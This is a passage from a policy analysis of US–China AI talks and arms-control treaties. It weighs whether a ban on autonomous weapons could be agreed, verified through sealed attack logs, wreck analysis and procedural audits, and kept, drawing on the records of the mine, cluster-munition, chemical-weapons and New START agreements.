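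It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November Abiri (2026), in an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still expected it that month and proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By 5 December, no outlet appears to have reported that the meeting was held, postponed or cancelled. The officials may have met privately. But the AI talks are part of the trade consultations, so a trade dispute can delay them, and Washington had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

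It would be easy to tell whether an AI channel between Washington and Beijing worked. Operators have tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour for decades, and Washington and Beijing could test an AI channel with invented incidents and record how long each side took to reply. The most important test would come during a dispute, because Beijing closed military channels over Taiwan in 2022, when they would have been most useful. If the AI channel stayed open through the next such dispute, that would be evidence that the commitment had changed what the two governments do.

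Counting actual incidents would take much longer. If the two countries had ten serious AI incidents a year and the channel halved that number, researchers would need about four and a half years of records from before the channel opened and another four and a half from after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Nobody is known to be keeping such records.

### The Chinese ship again

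The false report about the Chinese ship was an American error that threatened American interests. Washington could have required its analysts to check a chatbot's claims without any assurance from Beijing, so Brekelmans's dilemma does not explain why it had no such rule. The United States had not turned its own Declaration into orders for its analysts.

Washington would probably not have reported the error through the incident channel. An AI mistake in a classified report, which officers corrected before anyone was hurt, is very different from the accidents Triolo and Chan described. To report it, Washington would have had to reveal something about its signals intelligence and admit that it had been preparing to board a Chinese ship. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Bessent proposed the alert system, though no source connects the two. The understanding reached in Shenzhen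 would not have helped either, because people were involved in every decision.

If the boarding had gone ahead, a channel between the two militaries would have mattered more, but a state that had boarded the ship on purpose would also have called it a mistake. Beijing did not believe the detailed American explanation for the Belgrade bombing, even though compensation came with it. After a boarding, the Americans could have released the ship at once and shown Chinese officials the manifest and the chatbot's answer, which would have been harder to fake than an explanation by phone. Officers are more likely to do this quickly if the two militaries have already agreed on who calls whom and what they may disclose. The planned memorandum on crisis communications could settle that.

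## Whether a treaty could be agreed, verified and kept

Voluntary measures have a poor record in a crisis, but treaties fail too, so that record alone does not justify a treaty on autonomous weapons. States would have to agree on one, find a way to check that others obey it, and keep it when a war makes it inconvenient. Earlier arms treaties give some idea of how likely they are to do all three.

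### Treaties made outside the CCW

Governments that could not get a ban through the CCW have twice negotiated one elsewhere. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to tighten the rules on landmines but not to ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign a ban on antipersonnel mines by the end of the following year, and 122 did so in Ottawa. The final negotiating conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and pulled out when it could not get them.

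Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar path. In 2007 a group of states frustrated by the CCW began what became the Oslo Process and had a treaty text 15 months later. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, point to four features of that process. Participants committed themselves to the goal before negotiations began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The CCW kept discussing a weaker text until 2011 and then gave up.

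Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. It would probably get enough votes, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October 2026. The General Assembly could also adopt a treaty itself, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, a week after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020.

Membership is a harder problem than procedure. The cluster munitions treaty drew in governments that had the weapons. Britain had used them in Iraq in 2003, and members have since destroyed more than a million, according to the ICRC. But in 2021 Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. If governments like these stayed out, a treaty might bind mostly states without such weapons.

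### What a treaty does when major powers stay out

Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel among the 35 states outside the mine ban. None of these five has joined the cluster munitions treaty. Still, Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the mine ban with reducing production and virtually ending transfers. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016 and blamed the political climate as well as falling orders, although the United States had never joined the cluster munitions treaty.

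A weapons ban has much less effect on non-members in war. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all non-members, used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026, and that the United States and Turkey plan to send more to Ukraine. There has been no confirmed use by any of the 112 members since 2008. That is an impressive record, but many of them joined because they did not expect to need the weapon.

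A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would do little about the confrontations that matter most for unintended escalation, those between the United States and China or Russia. It would work mainly through markets, by giving drone makers that wanted to sell to members a reason to leave out the banned functions. But a company can easily sell the same drone with a function enabled for one customer and disabled for another, which it cannot do with a cluster bomb.

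### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Inspectors can often verify a limit on missiles by physical measurement. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, so the Soviet Union had to scrap its SS-20s but could keep its SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes this method and argues that there is no equivalent for AI.

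Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that control software may be the only difference between a drone that needs an operator's command to fire and one that picks its own targets. Even if inspectors read the program and found no autonomous attack function, the owner could load a version with one soon after they left. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on such weapons, likewise called proving the absence of an autonomous option "virtually impossible" in a working paper (ICRAC, 2018). A commission advising the US government described AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable".

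Armed forces would also refuse to show inspectors the program. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that can prove a weapon is absent from its bases only by revealing where the bases are. The problem would be worse with targeting software, because an inspector who learned how a program recognises a tank would also know how to disguise one.

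How much certainty a treaty needs is a political decision. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley is writing about limits on training advanced AI models, but opponents of a weapons treaty could also treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

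### Logs, wrecks and procedures

One way to verify a treaty is to check attacks after they happen. In 2013, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed that a treaty should require a person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and require armed forces to keep sealed evidence of it. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. The weapon would separately record when it fired.

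A computer would then turn each record into a short code, called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code, but nobody could reconstruct the record from the code. The station would send its code to the weapon right after the attack, and the weapon would store it as evidence that the two were in contact. An international body would collect only the codes. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, it could ask for the full record of an attack and check that the record produced the same code.

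This would let states provide proof without revealing secrets, and armed forces already record most remote attacks. Random checks would also be effective. If one in 100 recorded attacks had no operator, inspectors who examined 300 random records would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one such attack.

But a state that wanted to cheat would not record those attacks, so inspectors would need evidence from outside the system. If they could collect wrecked drones at random from the battlefield and look for the matching records, and 5 per cent of the drones had attacked without a record, 60 wrecks would give them about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such drone. In practice the side that shot the drones down would choose which wrecks to hand over. A record might also be missing only because the enemy had destroyed the control station. Altmann acknowledges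 that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and that weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need a different procedure.

A drone's wreckage may help show whether it acted autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously, while one without an AI chip probably did not. Reactions too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adapting together, would also raise suspicion of autonomy. These clues are weaker for sophisticated military drones, which may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. UN experts alleged in 2021 that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya, but the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way.

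Other proposals would check the weapon beforehand. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, would keep most of a drone's software secret and let inspectors see only the part that releases weapons. If that part could receive orders from any secret part, inspectors would assume that AI could fire the weapon. This is much less intrusive than inspecting all the software, and a hash of the inspected code could reveal later changes if inspectors returned to check it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building such checks into AI chips, but notes that a state could at any moment stop a system that only verifies, and break its commitments.

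None of these methods would have caught the false report on the Chinese ship, because the chatbot controlled no weapon. For decision-support systems, inspectors could examine procedures instead of code. They would ask whether an armed force has a rule for verifying AI-generated claims, whether its staff have trained on it, and whether records from exercises show them following it. The International Civil Aviation Organization already audits governments this way, checking their systems for overseeing air safety rather than inspecting every aircraft. But armed forces may stop following good procedures on the first day of a war, as the ignored alerts before the Minab strike show.

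### How arms treaties have held up

Many arms control agreements do not provide for inspections. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

| Treaty | Major powers outside | Checks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
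| Biological weapons, 1972 | None | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme after joining |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | None | Permanent inspectorate | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India | Members' annual reports; monitoring by campaigners | Five members left, and Ukraine uses mines while still a member |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | United States, Russia, China, India | Members' annual reports; monitoring by campaigners | Lithuania left |
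| New START, 2010 | China | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

The mine ban has lasted without inspectors partly because mines stay in the ground as evidence. Autonomous weapons leave damage that looks like the damage from any other weapon, so campaigners could not monitor a ban on them as easily.

The chemical weapons ban has the strongest checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how inspectors visit declared sites, take samples and compare governments' annual declarations with trade records. By 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, kept part of its programme. Investigators from the treaty's organisation later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on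 the town of Ltamenah in 2017. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, which Russia denies.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site, but none had taken place by 2021, according to a source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Enforcement has depended more on voting rules. In November 2017 Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end an investigation that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. The following June the treaty's members voted by 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia could have stopped both steps under the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

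The ban on chemical weapons still seems to constrain its members. No government openly keeps them for use in war, and nobody has shown that either side has fired nerve agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The treaty may not be the only reason, because chemical weapons are less useful against troops with masks and protective suits. Armies have a stronger motive to keep drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operator than they have to keep chemical weapons.

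### Leaving the mine ban

Countries may leave a weapons treaty when they expect to need the weapon it forbids, as five members of the antipersonnel mine ban did. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed. According to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, Poland had destroyed its last stocks in 2016. It now plans to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland intends to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

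Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) explains that a withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect only after six months, and not while the departing state is at war. Because Ukraine was at war, it could not leave, and in July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not allow. It has since made and used mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped by drones. The withdrawal rule did not stop a state fighting for its survival from using mines, but it meant that Ukraine was openly breaking the law.

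Laurynas Kasčiūnas, then Lithuania's defence minister, defended the country's exit from the cluster munitions treaty by saying that such conventions matter when all countries adhere to them (Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*). The same reasoning could seriously weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, because its most exposed members would be the first to want drones that work despite jamming. However, 162 states remain in the mine ban treaty, and Lebanon joined it in 2026 during a conflict.

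### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. The US State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the previous year and might have exceeded it slightly. So the limits roughly held for several years without inspections, but both sides could watch missile silos and submarines by satellite, and they could not watch software that way.

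New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" not to do anything drastic for six months. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two governments were no longer discussing the matter. China says its arsenal is too small for it to join, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). A voluntary understanding was quicker to arrange than a new treaty, but after the six months neither side had any commitment to keep.

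### What legal force adds and costs

A binding treaty changes what happens inside a country. The mine ban requires members to punish violations, and in Britain the Landmines Act of 1998 makes using or possessing an antipersonnel mine a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Courts can also apply a treaty against a government's wishes. In 2024 a Dutch appeals court relied partly on the Arms Trade Treaty when it ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. The Supreme Court later returned the decision to the government but required it to reassess the export licence. A court could hardly have based such an order on the REAIM Call to Action, which is not legally binding.

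A treaty also makes withdrawal slower and more public. To leave the mine ban, Poland had to pass a new law and give six months' notice. The United States never joined the ban but voluntarily limited its use of mines through presidential policy, and the incoming Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025 (Common Dreams, *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, 2026).

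Making rules legally binding takes time, though how much depends heavily on the forum. The Ottawa and Oslo processes each took less than a year and a half, a small fraction of the time the CCW has already spent on autonomous weapons. Ratification can take longer. The US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999, and the United States has still not ratified it.

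Narrow scope is a larger drawback. Each of these treaties covers a kind of weapon that states could name and describe. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same limit, leaving out the analyst's chatbot and Maven's target lists.

Voluntary texts no longer have a clear advantage in membership. The mine ban treaty has 162 members and the cluster munitions treaty 112, each more than twice the number of states known to have endorsed the Political Declaration or the A Coruña text. Compared with the CCW process, however, a treaty would lose the participation of the major powers.

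### A trial of verification

Before negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, governments could test the claim that nobody can verify them. There are precedents in nuclear arms control. Britain and Norway began rehearsing in 2007 how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm the dismantling of a warhead without learning its design. Daley cites a group of scientific experts that spent two decades testing methods later included in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Altmann suggests that, before any treaty exists, armed forces could build confidence by keeping sealed records of attacks, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

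A useful trial would include people trying to cheat. One team would fly several hundred simulated attacks with identical drones. It would secretly let the software choose the target in some of them, leave other attacks out of the records and install updates after inspections. Inspectors from another country would receive only the codes, a sample of the full records and some wrecks. A third team would play a hostile intelligence service and try to work out from the same material how the drones find their targets.

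The trial would measure the share of hidden autonomous attacks that inspectors found, the share of honest attacks they wrongly called autonomous, and the number of secrets the third team uncovered. Wrong accusations matter as much as missed violations. If inspectors examined 300 honest attacks and misjudged 5 per cent, they would make 15 false accusations, probably enough to discredit them.

If the inspectors caught most of the cheating and the third team learned little, governments could no longer reject a treaty simply as unverifiable. If the inspectors failed, supporters would do better to seek limits on things outsiders can see, such as where and for how long forces use armed drones. Austria and the other states that asked for negotiations in November could run such a trial among themselves while the CCW's expert group works towards its 2028 deadline. They would need at least one partner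 that builds advanced military drones, because a method that works only on simple ones would not persuade the states that matter most.
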